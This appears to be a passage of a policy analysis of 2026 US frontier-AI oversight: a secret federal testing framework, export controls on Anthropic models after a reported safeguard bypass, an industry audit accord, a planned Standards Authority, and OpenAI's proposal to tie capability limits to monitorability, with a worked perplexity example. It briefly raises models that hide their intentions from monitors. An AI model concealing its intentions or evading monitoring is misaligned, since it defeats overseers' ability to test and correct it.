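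The administration finished the framework by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still confidential, and that neither the government nor the developers had to publish results or disclose who took part. Altman did confirm that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still not public on 13 October.

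The review also looks less voluntary in practice than on paper. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) explains that the government acted after a reported way to bypass the safeguards and ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's launch to a small group at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

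*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that developers now obey because they saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the result as an involuntary licensing regime. Their agreement makes the claim of forced licensing harder to dismiss as partisan, although two episodes in one month can't establish how the government treats every release.

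Keeping test questions secret is easy to justify. Developers could train their models on published questions, which would make the scores useless, and attackers might learn from a detailed test of cyberattacks.

This argument doesn't extend to the decision rule. The government could publish how long a review takes, what records a developer must submit, how confident officials must be before they ask for a delay, and how a developer can appeal, without revealing any test questions. Without such rules, a developer can't plan its tests around the standard, and an official could apply a stricter one to a company the president dislikes. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the government gives one political party early access to a model before an election. Outsiders couldn't easily detect such favouritism while the rules stay secret.

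Evidence for blocking a model can also be too weak. Outsiders can't tell whether the reported bypass of Anthropic's safeguards justified 18 days without the models, because they don't know what the government had to establish before it acted. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Biometric Update describes a lighter proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University. Developers wouldn't need a licence, but they would confidentially notify a regulator, assess and reduce the risk, and restrict access to serious cyber abilities.

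### The accord and the Standards Authority

On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that relies on self-policing. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists its four commitments: internal controls on models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes that developers choose their own auditor because this avoids the problems of government licensing, but it also lets them avoid a strict auditor. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Cato thinks the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks its public promise.

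The signatories agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. The companies will also write those standards, so an audit could confirm that a developer follows its own rules without showing that the rules require enough evidence.

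A common standard would be harder for one company to bend. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, and that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

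The companies modeled the authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. But FINRA works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine brokers or expel them from the business. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that their plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Without a regulator behind it, the authority might be unable to do much about a developer that leaves.

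The planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Accreditation could partly fix the accord's weakness, since a developer could no longer hire just anyone as an auditor. The working group has not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members think the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has too few resources for the work, but more testing by the authority might duplicate what CAISI already does.

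People under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group may not have approached either of them, but the list suggests that few people have the necessary expertise and that the same people could easily end up writing standards, testing models and overseeing a developer.

### Capability limits tied to monitoring

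OpenAI proposed a more specific kind of shared threshold on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on successive levels of capability and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. To pass the first, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models. This matters for the evidence as much as for the danger, because a model that hides its intentions makes every later test of its behaviour less reliable. The proposal does not specify numerical thresholds for capability or monitoring, or who would enforce the limits.

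To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small units called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. For a passage of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

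Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity suits a shared threshold in one respect, because it changes smoothly as models improve and has no maximum score for them to reach.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, according to Infocom, a Greek outlet relaying TechCrunch. One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, $e^{-500}$. If the first divides the passage into 250 tokens, its perplexity is $e^2$, or 7.4. If the second divides it into 200 longer tokens, its perplexity is $e^{2.5}$, or 12.2. The higher perplexity makes the second model look weaker, although both predict the passage equally well.

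Developers could remove this difference by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would also have to use the same text and make sure no model had been trained on it. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could make a model much better at cyberattacks by letting it reason for longer and giving it better tools, without changing its perplexity. Perplexity could therefore give early warning that a new base model needs closer study, but rating a model's capability as low enough should also depend on tests of the complete system with its best tools.

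### Small developers and large ones

Shared standards would help a cautious developer. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A common minimum would also give OpenAI and Anthropic less reason to lower their own requirements in response to competitors.

Testing and audit costs would weigh more heavily on small developers. If a full set of tests and an audit cost $2 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while one with $10 million would spend 20%. 李 reports fears that the Standards Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-source models, who might have little say in its rules. Meta and many of these developers would probably not be covered by the first round of assessments, but could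 face the standards later if their models became capable enough. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) relays a related warning from Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies might use safety concerns to obtain rules that act as a "moat" against competitors.

SB 53's revenue limit protects small companies, but a small company can still build a dangerous model. A trigger based on capability would close that gap, and public funding for the tests could reduce the burden on small companies. Public funding would also reduce the influence of the large developers. Newman and colleagues doubt that industry initiatives can count as independent when the leading developers provide nearly all their money.

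A standard for records would cost small developers much less than a standard for tests. A company can keep complete records even if it can't afford an expert red team. According to Business Today, OpenAI wrote in September that standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". An auditor could check whether a developer's records meet such a definition without deciding whether the model is safe.
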